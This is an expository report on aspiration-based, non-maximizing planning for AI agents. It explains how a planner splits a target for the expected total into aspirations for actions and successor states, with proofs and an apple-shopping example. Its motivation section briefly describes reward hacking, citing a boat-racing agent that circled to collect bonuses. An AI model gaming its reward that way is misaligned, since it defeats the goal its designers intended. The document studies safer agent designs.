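# How a non-maximizing planner splits its aspiration into aspirations for actions and successor states

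## The task: reaching a target on average without maximizing

Aspiration-based planning is a way to design software agents that pursue a goal over many steps. Most planning algorithms search for the course of action with the highest expected score. An aspiration-based planner instead takes a target value, or a range of values, for the expected total of some measured quantity. If its aspiration is ten apples, a plan expected to yield forty misses the target, as does a plan expected to yield none.

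Chance affects every step of such an errand. A bus may run late or a shop may have sold out, so the planner has to revise what it still aims for as it goes, and the revised aims have to average out to the original one. Most of the mathematics behind the approach concerns this revision.

### Why give up the score

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) starts from familiar objections to maximizing. Many tasks do not fit into a single number. People's preferences are hard to learn, and harder to combine when several people have a stake. If the score is slightly wrong, an agent that maximizes it will tend to end up exactly where the score is wrong, which researchers call reward hacking. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) gives the example of a boat-racing game in which the trained agent went round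 in circles collecting bonuses instead of racing.

SatisfIA's *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, a 2024 post from the research project behind the method, goes further and doubts that any score is safe to maximize, given how little philosophers agree on whether there are moral truths. Even if such a score existed, it might be too complicated to write down in computable form, and it might be impossible to check that a machine followed it. The project's rule is therefore that an advanced AI agent must not maximize any function of the world's state or history. The agent may still do some optimization internally, for instance of how random its own behavior is. SatisfIA asks readers to accept all this as a working premise, which seems the right way to treat it.

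These arguments make a clearer case against maximizing than for targets. A badly chosen quantity is still badly chosen if the agent aims for a moderate amount of it, and an agent whose aspiration is at the top of the possible range is still maximizing. The wording of the target also matters. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described "satisficing" as searching until some option is good enough. Dumas points out that a maximizer also satisfies this definition, since the best option is good enough. Dumas therefore defined an agent that aims for an expected gain equal to its target and no more.

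### Where the method comes from

Dumas wrote his report during a bachelor's internship at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, supervised by Jobst Heitzig. He modified Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. The results looked promising in simple repeated choices between slot machines but were unstable elsewhere. His forum post on the work, *Aspiration based Q-learning*, gives a plausible reason for the instability. A maximizer only has to identify the best action, whereas an agent that rescales a target from step to step needs accurate numerical estimates.

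Heitzig then set learning aside and assumed that the agent already has a good enough model of the world to plan. According to SatisfIA, this "worked much better" and let the group concentrate on decisions. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs [Aspiration-based designs]* (Heitzig, 2024) collects five posts from around spring 2024. They begin with a single exact target, move on to intervals, and in *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketch the case of several quantities at once. The conference paper by Dima and colleagues develops that sketch in full, and a corrected version followed in February 2025.

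### The decision process

The planner models its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which has a finite set of actions and a finite set of states, including a starting state s₀ and one or more terminal states where the episode ends. In this model, taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The planner always knows which state it is in.

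Dima and colleagues also assume that the process has no loops, meaning that the agent can never return to a state it has left. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the description of a state can include the time. "At home at nine" and "at home at ten" are then different states, so any errand with a deadline is free of loops. Without loops, one can calculate everything backwards from the terminal states.

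This report uses an example from SatisfIA. An agent at home wants apples. It can walk to the market, which always works. It can take public transport, which gets it there with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home with nothing. Or it can stay at home all day. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples, and the episode ends.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The paper allows policies with memory. The agent carries a memory state m, which starts at m₀, and the policy π assigns to each pair (m, s) a probability distribution over pairs (a, m′) of an action and a new memory state. The agent will use this memory to store its current aspiration. A policy with only one memory state is memoryless, and a memoryless policy that never randomizes assigns one action to each state.

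The agent's actions change certain measured quantities, called *evaluation metrics*, such as the number of apples in a basket or the amount of money spent. With d metrics, the change during one step is a list of d numbers, f(s, a, s′), called the *Delta* of that step. The *Total* is the sum of all Deltas over the episode. Delta and Total correspond to reward and return in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the method does not assume larger values are better.

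Now fix a policy. Let V(m, s) be the expected Total still to come from state s with memory m, and let Q(s, a, m) be the expected Total still to come once the agent has settled on action a and its memory holds m. Two equations, the Bellman equations, tie them together:

V(m, s) = Σ π(a, m′ | m, s) · Q(s, a, m′), summed over all pairs (a, m′)

Q(s, a, m) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + V(m, s′) ), summed over all s′

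V is zero at terminal states. The equations differ from the textbook version only in that V, Q and f are vectors, so the equations hold for each metric separately.

For example, suppose money is a second metric, with invented prices of three euros for a pack and one euro for the ride. Under the policy "take public transport, then buy one pack", the future Total from the market is (3 apples, 3 euros). From home, after choosing the ride, it is 2/3 · (3, 1 + 3) + 1/3 · (0, 1) = (2, 3). On average, the agent gets two apples and spends three euros, although no single trip yields two apples.

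### Arithmetic with sets

Aspirations can be ranges, so the planner has to calculate with sets of values. A set is *convex* if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A *polytope* here is the smallest convex set containing a given finite set of points, such as a convex polygon with its interior. The simplest full-dimensional polytopes are *simplices*, which have d + 1 corners in d dimensions. They are segments on a line, triangles in a plane and tetrahedra in space.

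Multiplying a set by a number means multiplying each of its points by that number, and adding two sets means adding every point of one to every point of the other. For example, half of the interval from 0 to 4 is the interval from 0 to 2, and half of the interval from 6 to 8 is the interval from 3 to 4. The sum of these halves is the interval from 3 to 6, because the smallest possible sum is 0 + 3 and the largest is 2 + 4. Its width, 3, is the average of the original widths, 4 and 2.

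Half of a convex set plus half of the same set gives back the original set. The set {0, 1} is not convex, and the same operation on it produces {0, ½, 1}, which includes a new point. An agent that mixes actions at random repeatedly forms such weighted sums, and if its aspirations are convex, it can do so without leaving them.

### What the agent can reach

Some targets are out of reach. No policy in the shopping example brings home seven apples on average. The *feasible set* of a state, F(s), contains every expected future Total that some policy can achieve from there, and F(s, a) is the corresponding set after action a. (Dima and colleagues write these sets with a script V and a script Q.) They obey the same kind of recursion as V and Q, with sets in place of points:

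F(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + F(s′) ), summed over all s′

F(s) = all points that lie in Σ p(a) · F(s, a) for some probability distribution p over the actions

A terminal state has the feasible set {0}. Counting only apples, the feasible set at the market runs from 3 to 6, since the agent can mix the two purchases in any proportion. It is the same after the decision to walk. After the decision to ride, it is two-thirds of that interval plus one-third of {0}, which gives 2 to 4. Staying home gives {0}. By mixing walking, riding and staying home, the agent can reach any average from 0 to 6.

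The environment fixes the weights p in the first equation, but the agent chooses them in the second. The agent can therefore compensate for options that miss the target by adjusting how often it takes each one, but it can't adjust the probabilities of what happens after it acts.

Feasible sets are always convex polytopes, and Dima and colleagues prove that F(s) is the smallest convex set containing the expected Totals of the memoryless policies that never randomize. Every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart that takes each action in each state equally often on average, so the two have the same expected Total. Each corner of the feasible set is the furthest point in some direction, so a policy that reaches it maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics, and maximizing a weighted sum never requires randomness. The proof uses maximization only to describe what is possible, and the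 agent itself need not maximize.

With several metrics, a feasible set can have many corners and a very complicated shape, because the number of non-randomizing policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The paper's algorithm therefore works inside a simplex spanned by only d + 1 chosen policies.

### The task

The user specifies a convex polytope E₀ of acceptable values, the initial aspiration. A policy fulfills it if the expected Total of the whole episode lies inside:

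V(m₀, s₀) ∈ E₀

Dima and colleagues illustrate this with an order for ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any combination, at no more than one euro each. With o oranges, a apples and a cost of c euros, the aspiration is the set of all (o, a, c) with o and a at least zero and c ≤ o + a = 10. The definition should also require c ≥ 0, since otherwise the cost has no lower bound. The set is then a flat rectangle with corners (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0), (0, 10, 10) and (10, 0, 10). The user builds acceptable trade-offs into the shape of the set, without specifying an exchange rate between fruit and money.

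The word "expected" also matters in this example, because it means the agent only has to meet its targets on average. The price limit applies to the average total bill, so a two-euro orange is fine if cheaper fruit makes up for it. The agent may also buy five pieces on one trip and fifteen on another. In the discussion under *Aspiration based Q-learning*, a reader worried that a powerful agent would go to unreasonable lengths to make the exact number as likely as possible. The reply was that the algorithm does not take that probability into account, only the average over many trials. This removes one incentive to overdo things, but it does not constrain the outcome of any individual trip.

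Users who care about individual outcomes can partly control them by choosing different metrics. If a metric has Delta 1 when the episode ends in a certain group of states and 0 otherwise, its expected Total is the probability of ending there. With such metrics, users can set an aspiration of, for example, at least a 95 percent chance of getting home before the battery runs out and at most a 1 percent chance of breaking something on the way.

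### The obvious solution, and what is wrong with it

For a single metric and a single target value there is a very easy way to succeed. Compute the policy with the highest expected Total and the policy with the lowest. At the start of the episode, toss a suitably weighted coin and follow one of the two policies to the end. The probability of choosing the maximizing policy should be

p = (target − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

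In the shopping example, a target of 2.5 apples gives p = 2.5/6, or 5/12. The agent walks to the market and buys six apples with probability 5/12 and otherwise stays at home, so it gets exactly 2.5 apples on average. As SatisfIA observes, every target between the two extremes is possible, and no target outside them is. Similarly, with d metrics, a lottery among at most d + 1 non-randomizing policies can reach any point of the feasible set.

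SatisfIA rejects the lottery as catastrophic for safety. Suppose someone asks an agent to return the Earth's climate to its pre-industrial state and uses global mean temperature as the metric. The agent could meet this target in expectation by randomizing between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with suitably chosen probabilities. The constraint on the expected Total therefore isn't enough to make the agent moderate, and any moderation has to come from which of the many successful policies it picks.

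Tossing the coin again at each step is not much better. SatisfIA considers an agent that has the same fixed probability at every step of taking the action with the highest achievable Total, and otherwise takes the one with the lowest. Some probability gives the right average; in the shopping example it is about 0.54. SatisfIA says it is unclear how to compute this probability in practice. That seems overstated, since one could find it by bisection, calculating the average for each trial value backwards through the process. The better objection is that the agent still does something extreme at every step, even when the extremes cancel out in the Total.

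Both schemes fix their odds at the start and then ignore the intermediate options. The agent can instead update its aspiration as it goes. In each state, it holds a *state-aspiration* for the Total still to come. It uses this to derive an *action-aspiration* for each action it is considering, then draws one of those actions at random. Once it sees which state the action led to, it derives a new state-aspiration for that state. At each split, the new aspirations must be feasible, and their average, with the Deltas included, must lie within the aspiration they came from. This lets the agent use a middling action whenever one is available, such as taking the bus with a target of 2.5 apples, and it need not decide on the first morning whether to spend the whole episode at one extreme.

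## The two conditions a split must meet, and why they suffice

Dima and colleagues first present the method as a general scheme, Algorithm 1 in their paper. The algorithm leaves open how the agent splits an aspiration and lists only the conditions every split must meet. Any splitting rule that meets them brings the expected Total into the initial aspiration.

### The scheme line by line

The scheme consists of two procedures that call each other. The first applies when the agent is in a non-terminal state s and holds a state-aspiration E, a nonempty subset of the feasible set F(s).

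1. The agent looks for an action-aspiration E(a) inside F(s, a) for each action a, and for probabilities p(a), such that Σ p(a) · E(a) ⊆ E.
2. It draws an action a with these probabilities and passes E(a) to the second procedure.

The second procedure applies once the agent has settled on an action but has not yet performed it.

3. The agent looks for a state-aspiration E(s′) inside F(s′) for each possible successor s′, such that Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + E(s′) ) ⊆ E(a).
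4. It performs a and observes which successor follows.
5. If s′ is terminal, it stops. Otherwise it returns to the first procedure with s′ and E(s′).

The requirement in step 1 is the *action condition*, and the one in step 3 is the *successor condition*. The Delta appears only in the successor condition, because an aspiration always concerns the Total still to come. An agent that aspires to five apples and gets three in the current step then aspires to two more.

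In the shopping example, suppose the agent is at home and aspires to between 2 and 3 apples. It has at least two valid splits, which the scheme does not rank. In the first, the agent rides with certainty and keeps the interval from 2 to 3 as its action-aspiration. If the ride succeeds, it then aspires to between 3 and 4.5 apples at the market, and if the ride fails, to exactly 0. Two-thirds of the interval from 3 to 4.5 plus one-third of {0} is the interval from 2 to 3, as the successor condition requires. In the second, the agent walks with probability 2/3, aspiring to between 3 and 4 apples, and otherwise stays at home with aspiration {0}. The average then runs from 2 to about 2.67, which also lies within the original interval.

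Every part of a split must be feasible, even if the parts average to the right value. For example, an agent aspiring to 2.5 apples could toss a coin between walking to the market with an aspiration of 2 and riding with an aspiration of 3. The average is 2.5, but an agent that has walked cannot leave the market with fewer than three apples, so the aspiration of 2 is infeasible. The parts must also be nonempty, because a sum that includes the empty set is itself empty, and the empty set lies within every aspiration.

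### Who sets the weights

As in the equations for feasible sets, the agent chooses the weights in the action condition but not in the successor condition.

If the agent's target is 2.5 apples, walking yields too much and staying at home too little, but the agent can combine them by walking with probability 5/6 and aspiring to three apples when it walks. It can also exclude any unwanted action by giving it probability zero. It can't change the chance that the ride fails, which is one in three, and a failed ride always yields nothing. The aspiration at the market therefore has to be one and a half times the aspiration for the ride. If that is more than six apples, the agent should have given the ride a lower aspiration or not taken it.

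Dima and colleagues call the split over successors the easier part. Its weights are known in advance, so the agent only has to find sets that fit them. For the split over actions, the agent has to find both sets and weights that fit together.

### Why a valid split always exists

The two equations for feasible sets guarantee that a valid split exists. In the first, F(s, a) equals the weighted average of the successors' feasible sets, with the Deltas added. In the second, F(s) equals the set of all mixtures of the sets F(s, a). Dima and colleagues call both equations straightforward to verify and omit the argument, but it is short and shows where the two conditions come from.

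To prove the first equation, suppose some policy achieves the expected Total x after action a. Its expected Total from each successor s′ is in F(s′) by definition. By the Bellman equation for Q, x is the weighted average of these points with the Deltas added, so x lies on the right-hand side. Conversely, choose any point from each F(s′) and a policy that achieves it. The agent can perform a, see which successor it reaches and follow the policy chosen for that successor. This achieves the weighted average with the Deltas added, so everything on the right-hand side is feasible.

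The second equation works the same way. A policy in state s draws an action and perhaps a new memory state. For each action, the expected Total is an average of points in F(s, a), which is also in F(s, a) because that set is convex. Conversely, the agent can draw an action from any distribution p and then follow a policy that achieves the chosen point for that action. The sets are convex by induction backwards from the end of the episode, because {0} is convex, weighted sums of convex sets are convex, and a mixture of two mixtures of actions is again a mixture of actions.

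Suppose the agent holds a feasible state-aspiration E, and pick any point e in it. By the second equation, there are probabilities p(a) and one feasible point for each action such that the points, weighted by these probabilities, average to e. Using these single points as action-aspirations meets the action condition. The first equation similarly shows that the successor condition can be met. A feasible aspiration can therefore always be split into feasible parts, so the agent can always continue. Single points are the crudest split, since larger sets leave more room for later choices, but Dima and colleagues note that the scheme remains correct even with single points.

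For this argument, it is enough that the left-hand side of each equation lies within the right-hand side. The planner can therefore replace the feasible sets with smaller sets that have the same property, provided these still contain only 0 at terminal states. Dima and colleagues rely on this to replace complicated feasible sets with simplices.

### The proof

The claim is that an agent following the scheme from any state s with any feasible aspiration E has an expected future Total inside E, and that the same holds after it has chosen an action. The proof uses backward induction. Since the process has no loops, we can list the states starting with the terminal ones, so that each state comes after all its possible successors.

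At a terminal state the only feasible aspiration is {0}, and the future Total is 0, so the claim holds.

Now take a non-terminal state s and assume that the claim holds for all its successors. Suppose that the agent has chosen action a with action-aspiration E(a). Its expected future Total is

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + V(s′) )

where V(s′) is the expected Total from s′ on. By assumption, each V(s′) lies in E(s′). The whole sum is therefore one of the points on the left-hand side of the successor condition, so it lies in E(a).

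Before the agent draws its action, its expected future Total is Σ p(a) · Q(a), where Q(a) is the expected Total after a. The previous step showed that each Q(a) lies in E(a), so by the action condition the sum lies in E. This proves the claim for s, and repeating the step for earlier states proves it for the starting state.

An agent may also randomize its choice of split, for instance by picking at random which actions to consider. Each split it might pick gives an expected Total inside E, and because E is convex, the average of these expected Totals is inside E too.

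The scheme can start even if only part of the user's aspiration E₀ lies in F(s₀). The agent starts with that part, and whatever fulfills it also fulfills E₀. If no part of E₀ lies in F(s₀), no policy can fulfill E₀, because F(s₀) contains the expected Total of every policy with finite memory. In a finite process without loops, this includes policies that remember the entire history. The scheme therefore fulfills E₀ whenever any policy can.

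### Why the agent has to remember its aspiration

Suppose the agent at home aspires to exactly three apples and tosses a fair coin between walking and riding, with an action-aspiration of three apples either way. If it walks, it arrives at the market with an aspiration of 3 and buys one pack. If it rides, it arrives with an aspiration of 4.5, because the ride might have failed, and tosses another coin between one pack and two. The market is the same state in both cases, so the agent can't tell from its surroundings alone whether to buy one pack or toss the coin. It therefore stores its current aspiration in memory.

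Every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected Total, but it is harder to find. In the example, an agent following the memoryless policy buys two packs with probability 1/5 whenever it is at the market. That gives 3.6 apples on average after walking and 2.4 after choosing the ride, or three overall. To find the 1/5, one has to work out how often the agent reaches the market by each route and with which aspiration. In a long episode, this means following up every aspiration the agent might come to hold, whereas an agent with memory only has to deal with the one it actually holds.

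### Why the target has to be an average

Each step of the proof relied on the fact that an expected Total depends on later events only through the expected Totals of the successors. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) call a set of statistics *Bellman closed* if one can calculate their values after an action from the immediate reward and their values at the successors. The mean is Bellman closed on its own, but most other statistics are not.

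For example, no rule can derive the median of a trip from the medians of its continuations. Suppose the agent rides, and at the market it buys two packs with probability 60 percent and otherwise one. The median is six apples at the market, zero after a failed ride, and three for the whole trip. If the agent instead buys two packs with probability 90 percent, the medians at the two successors are still six and zero, but the median for the trip is now six. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) contains a proof that adding further statistics doesn't help, for the median or for any other quantile.

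A planner can still pass on a target for the median by tracking percentages rather than values, as *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) does. The failed rides are the worst third of all trips. Getting to the median takes another sixth of all trips, which is the worst quarter of those that reach the market. The median of the trip is therefore the 25 percent quantile at the market, which is three apples in the first case and six in the second. Unlike the values, the percentages average out across successors.

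A bound on the variance fails for a different reason. If the agent rides and always buys one pack, the outcome at each successor is certain, so both variances are zero. Yet the trip yields three apples or none, and its variance is 2. *Who Are I* (2021) traces this kind of inconsistency to the formula

var(X) = E[ var(X | Y) ] + var( E[X | Y] )

where Y is the intermediate outcome, here the success of the ride. Averaging the variances of the successors gives only the first term. The second depends on how far apart their means are.

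The variance of the Total under a given policy is nevertheless easy to calculate. It equals the mean of the squared Total, for which Dima and colleagues give a recursion, minus the square of the mean. Finding a policy that keeps the variance within a bound is much harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy achieves a given mean with at most a given variance. Their proof uses a process that has a 1/2 probability of ending immediately with zero reward. Otherwise it passes through n steps, and at the i-th step the agent either gains or loses a fixed amount rᵢ. The variance can be zero only if the agent can choose the signs so that the sum is exactly zero, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a well-known hard problem.

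Including the running total in the description of the state can bring some of these demands back into the scheme. The squared Total can then be a metric whose Delta arrives at the end of the episode. If the user also fixes the mean exactly, a bound on the variance becomes a bound on the expected value of this metric. Similarly, requiring a median of at least six apples is the same, apart from ties, as requiring at least an even chance of six or more. Including the running total increases the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

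### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes the agent's model is correct. Suppose the agent takes the bus with an aspiration of three apples and therefore aims for 4.5 at the market. If the bus actually reaches the market only half the time, the agent brings home 2.25 apples on average, and nothing in the scheme alerts it to the shortfall. The Deltas must also be right, at least on average.

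Dima and colleagues also assume finitely many states and actions and rule out loops, so the backward argument reaches the starting state after finitely many steps. They think one could allow loops and endless episodes with some extra work to check that the expectations are well defined, and that the proof idea would stay the same.

The two conditions are not enough if the process can loop. For example, suppose an agent at home can either shop or wait, and waiting leads back to exactly the same state. The agent aspires to three apples, waits, and passes the same aspiration on to the next day. The Delta is zero and the new aspiration is feasible, so the split meets both conditions. But the agent can repeat it forever and never buy an apple, in which case its expected Total is well defined but zero. With loops, the agent must therefore also be guaranteed to stop postponing eventually. A deadline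 guarantees this, because the only feasible aspiration on the last evening is zero.

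## Splitting an aspiration for a single metric

With a single metric, every feasible set is an interval, so the agent only needs to know its two endpoints. SatisfIA's basic algorithm uses this to turn the general scheme into a complete procedure for a single-number target, such as 2.5 apples.

### The procedure

Before the episode starts, the planner calculates the highest and lowest expected Total it could still achieve from every state and after every action. Both are zero at terminal states. Elsewhere, the highest values follow from

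high(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + high(s′) ), summed over all s′

high(s) = the largest high(s, a) of any action a

and the lowest values, low(s, a) and low(s), follow from the same equations with "smallest" in place of "largest". These are the expected Totals of a maximizing and a minimizing policy.

In a state s with aspiration e, the agent then does the following.

1. For each action a, it moves e to the nearest value between low(s, a) and high(s, a). This is clipping, and the result is the action-aspiration e(a).
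2. It picks an action a⁻ with e(a⁻) ≤ e and an action a⁺ with e(a⁺) ≥ e. These can be the same action.
3. It chooses a⁺ with probability p = (e − e(a⁻)) / (e(a⁺) − e(a⁻)), and otherwise a⁻. If the two action-aspirations are equal, any probability will do.
4. It calculates the relative position of its aspiration in the chosen action's interval, λ = (e(a) − low(s, a)) / (high(s, a) − low(s, a)).
5. It performs the action, observes the successor s′ and adopts the aspiration e(s′) = low(s′) + λ · (high(s′) − low(s′)).

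Step 2 always succeeds. The minimizing action's interval starts at low(s), which is at most e, so clipping to this interval never raises e. Likewise, clipping to the maximizing action's interval never lowers e.

The procedure meets both conditions of the general scheme exactly. The probability in step 3 makes the two action-aspirations average to e. For the successors, λ is the same whatever happens, so

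Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + e(s′) ) = (1 − λ) · low(s, a) + λ · high(s, a) = e(a)

The expected Total therefore equals the target whenever the target is feasible and the model is correct.

The Delta does not appear in step 5 because the action's interval already includes it and the successor's does not, so moving from one interval to the other accounts for it. If an action has only one possible outcome, the rule subtracts the Delta from the aspiration.

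### The apple market

In the shopping example, the feasible interval is 0 to 6 at home and 3 to 6 at the market. With a target of 2.5 apples, the three actions at home have these aspirations:

| Action | Feasible interval | Action-aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 only | 0 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |

Suppose the agent picks staying at home as a⁻ and walking as a⁺. Step 3 then produces the mixture from the previous section, in which the agent walks with probability (2.5 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 5/6 and stays at home with probability 1/6. If it walks, it arrives at the market with an aspiration of 3 and buys one pack.

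If one of the two candidates is the bus, the agent takes it with certainty, because the bus's action-aspiration already equals the target. The aspiration of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the bus reaches the market, the agent aspires to the value a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If the bus fails, it aspires to 0. These two aspirations average 2/3 · 3.75 = 2.5. At the market, the agent buys two packs with probability (3.75 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 1/4 and one pack otherwise.

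If the target is 3.5, the intervals for walking and the bus both contain it. The agent can choose between them by tossing a coin or on other grounds. If it walks, it aspires to 3.5 at the market. If it takes the bus and the bus arrives, it aspires to 5.25.

### When an action cannot meet the aspiration

When an action's interval doesn't contain the aspiration, clipping sets the action-aspiration to one end of the interval, so an agent that takes the action has to minimize or maximize from then on.

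If an action's interval lies entirely above the aspiration, as with walking and a target of 2.5, its action-aspiration is the lowest feasible value, so λ is 0 and the agent enters the next state with the aspiration low(s′). Only actions that can achieve this minimum have such a low action-aspiration, and the formula in step 3 gives all others probability zero. The aspiration is again at the bottom of the chosen action's interval, and the same happens at every later step, so the agent keeps minimizing the metric. Similarly, an action whose interval lies entirely below the aspiration leads to maximizing.

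In the shopping example, this only means that an agent that has walked must buy one pack. In a long episode, it could mean many steps of maximizing, which the method is supposed to prevent. The agent can avoid this by choosing an action whose interval contains the aspiration, but near the end of an episode there may be no such action. At the market, for example, each purchase yields a fixed number of apples, so no single purchase meets an aspiration of 3.75.

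SatisfIA suggests replacing the maximizing and minimizing policies with two more moderate reference policies. Suppose both policies randomize at the market, and one gets four apples on average and the other five. At home, the first stays in and the second walks. Walking now has the interval from 4 to 5, and an agent with a target of 2.5 walks with probability 5/8 and then aspires to four apples. It buys two packs a third of the time instead of always buying the minimum. However, the agent can no longer meet targets above five apples, and the bus no longer meets the target of 2.5 by itself, because its interval has shrunk to between 2.67 and 3.33.

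### Clipping or rescaling

The agent could also treat actions the way it treats successors, rather than clipping its aspiration. Each action-aspiration would then have the same relative position in the action's interval as the state-aspiration has in the state's interval. An aspiration in the middle of the range would stay in the middle throughout the episode, and the agent would never have to maximize or minimize.

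SatisfIA rejects this because it makes the results vary too much, even in very simple cases. Suppose an agent can buy no apple or one apple on each of two days, and its target is one apple in total. On the first day the feasible interval is 0 to 2, with the target in the middle. Buying nothing has the interval 0 to 1 and gets an action-aspiration of 0.5, while buying an apple has the interval 1 to 2 and gets 1.5, so the agent has to toss a coin. On the second day it aspires to half an apple whatever it did on the first, so it tosses another coin. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

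With clipping, both actions keep the aspiration of exactly one apple. If the agent buys an apple on the first day, it aspires to none on the second, and if it buys nothing, it aspires to one, so it always gets exactly one apple. Its action on the second day is extreme, but it is harmless and corrects for what the agent did on the first.

Rescaling also loses the advantage of the bus, which could meet the target of 2.5 without any randomizing at home. The target is 5/12 of the way up the interval at home, so rescaling would give the bus an action-aspiration of about 2.83. The agent would then have to stay at home with probability 2/17 to bring the average back down to 2.5.

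Under either rule, the agent works out each action-aspiration separately. It could get a better mixture by coordinating the aspirations of several actions, but SatisfIA avoids this because searching through pairs or larger sets of actions would make the calculation too slow.

### From a single value to an interval

If the target is an interval, such as 2 to 3 apples, the agent has to clip an interval instead of a number. It shifts its aspiration just far enough to fit into the action's feasible interval, and if the feasible interval is too narrow, it uses the whole feasible interval. It then picks a⁻ and a⁺ by comparing midpoints, with

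p = (m − m⁻) / (m⁺ − m⁻)

where m is the midpoint of the state-aspiration and m⁻ and m⁺ are the midpoints of the two action-aspirations. SatisfIA's published formula has the lower action in both places in the denominator, which would make it zero; the last one should be the upper action. After the outcome, the agent carries over the relative positions of both ends of the interval separately.

The procedure requires that no action-aspiration be wider than the state-aspiration it came from. The mixture of the two action-aspirations has midpoint (1 − p) · m⁻ + p · m⁺ = m, the same as the state-aspiration, and its width is an average of their widths, so it is no wider than the state-aspiration. It therefore lies inside the state-aspiration, and the action condition holds. The successor condition holds because the earlier calculation for λ applies to each end of the interval. By the proof for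 the general scheme, the expected Total lies in the initial interval if that interval is feasible.

For example, if the aspiration is 2 to 3 apples, walking gets the action-aspiration 3 to 4. To match the aspiration's midpoint of 2.5, the agent walks with probability 2.5/3.5 = 5/7 and otherwise stays at home, so the average number of apples is between about 2.14 and 2.86. If the agent ignored the width condition and gave walking its full interval of 3 to 6, the same midpoint rule would produce an average between about 1.67 and 3.33, and the agent could miss its target.

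The midpoint rule gives a stronger guarantee than the theorem. The midpoints average out exactly at both splits, and the only possible midpoint at the end of the episode is zero. By the same induction as before, the expected Total always equals the midpoint of the initial interval. An agent told to get 2 to 3 apples gets 2.5 on average, just like one told to get 2.5.

SatisfIA introduced intervals because hitting an exact value requires very precise and therefore unusual policies, which might be dangerous. With the midpoint rule, intervals help in a different way, because their width keeps the midpoint away from the extremes. For example, an agent that walks with an aspiration of 3 to 4 buys two packs a sixth of the time, whereas one with an aspiration of exactly 3 always has to buy the minimum.

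Dima and colleagues make more use of the leeway. With one metric, their agent chooses one action freely and mixes in a counteracting action only as much as necessary. If it chooses to walk and the counteracting action is staying at home, any probability of walking between 2/3 and 3/4 keeps the average between 2 and 3 apples. The agent uses the largest, 3/4, and gets 2.625 apples on average if it aims for the middle of the interval at the market.

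Their agent also treats successors differently, carrying over only the center of the action-aspiration by relative position. It then places a copy of the interval around the new center, shrinking the copy if it does not fit. Suppose the agent takes the bus with an aspiration of 2 to 3. The center, 2.5, becomes 3.75 at the market, so the new aspiration is 3.25 to 4.25. SatisfIA's rule would give 3 to 4.5.

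### Satisficing and quantilization

If the upper end of the initial interval is the highest feasible value, the task is to get at least a certain amount on average, which is a form of satisficing. An ordinary satisficer may still maximize, but an aspiration-based agent's behavior depends on how it splits the interval.

Under SatisfIA's rule, the upper end of the aspiration stays at the top of every later feasible interval, so the aspiration never rules out maximizing. But the agent aims for the midpoint. If its task is to get at least 2.5 apples, its aspiration is 2.5 to 6, and it gets 4.25 on average.

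Dima and colleagues point out that under the shrinking rule, a satisficer can turn into an agent that has to stay below the maximum. Suppose the agent takes the bus and aspires to at least three apples, so its action-aspiration is 3 to 4. The center of 3.5 becomes 5.25 at the market, and the new aspiration is 4.75 to 5.75. Buying two packs for certain, which would give six apples, is no longer acceptable because the market's feasible interval is wider than that of the bus.

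A *quantilizer* is an agent that takes a random action from the top few percent of some base distribution of actions, ranked by expected return. Dima and colleagues regard this as a kind of satisficing in which every feasible expected Total above a threshold has some probability. Their own method doesn't include quantilizers as a special case, because shrinking can cut off the highest values. They suggest instead carrying over the whole interval by relative position, as SatisfIA's earlier rule does, but this works only for a single metric.

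Even then, an aspiration for the Total doesn't specify which actions count as normal, as a quantilizer's base distribution does. The agent would have to bring in that information when it picks its candidate actions. This difference fits SatisfIA's description of its approach as "largely complementary" to quantilization and satisficing.

### Learning the intervals by trial and error

Dumas's Q-learning agents, which had no model of the world to plan with, used two related rules.

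His simpler rule, *local relative aspiration*, uses a fixed number λ between 0 and 1. In each state, the agent aims for the value a fraction λ of the way from its lowest action value to its highest. If no action has this value, the agent randomizes between the actions with the nearest values below and above it. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary Q-learning. Another intern proved that the values the agent learns converge for every λ.

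λ does not determine how much the agent gets. In one of Dumas's examples, an agent earns 20 if it makes the right choice twice in a row and nothing otherwise. It makes the right choice with probability λ each time, so it earns 20λ² on average. With λ = 1/2 it earns 5, not 10. A fixed λ can also make an agent toss coins unnecessarily, as in the two-day apple example.

*Aspiration rescaling* starts from a target for the whole episode. For each action, the agent learns its own expected return, a lower bound and an upper bound. After acting, it finds where that expected return lies between the two bounds and sets its next aspiration at the same relative position between the bounds in the new state. This is close to steps 4 and 5 of the planning algorithm, but the agent has to learn all three values at once while they influence one another.

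Dumas tested deep-learning versions in three small environments. The first was a repeated choice between slot machines with noisy payouts. In the second, a boat on a grid earned 3 points for crossing an arrow in the right direction and lost 1 point for any other move. In the third, an agent in an empty room got a reward only for reaching a goal in the corner, and the reward was larger if it got there faster. The rewards were scaled so that a perfect maximizer would get 1.

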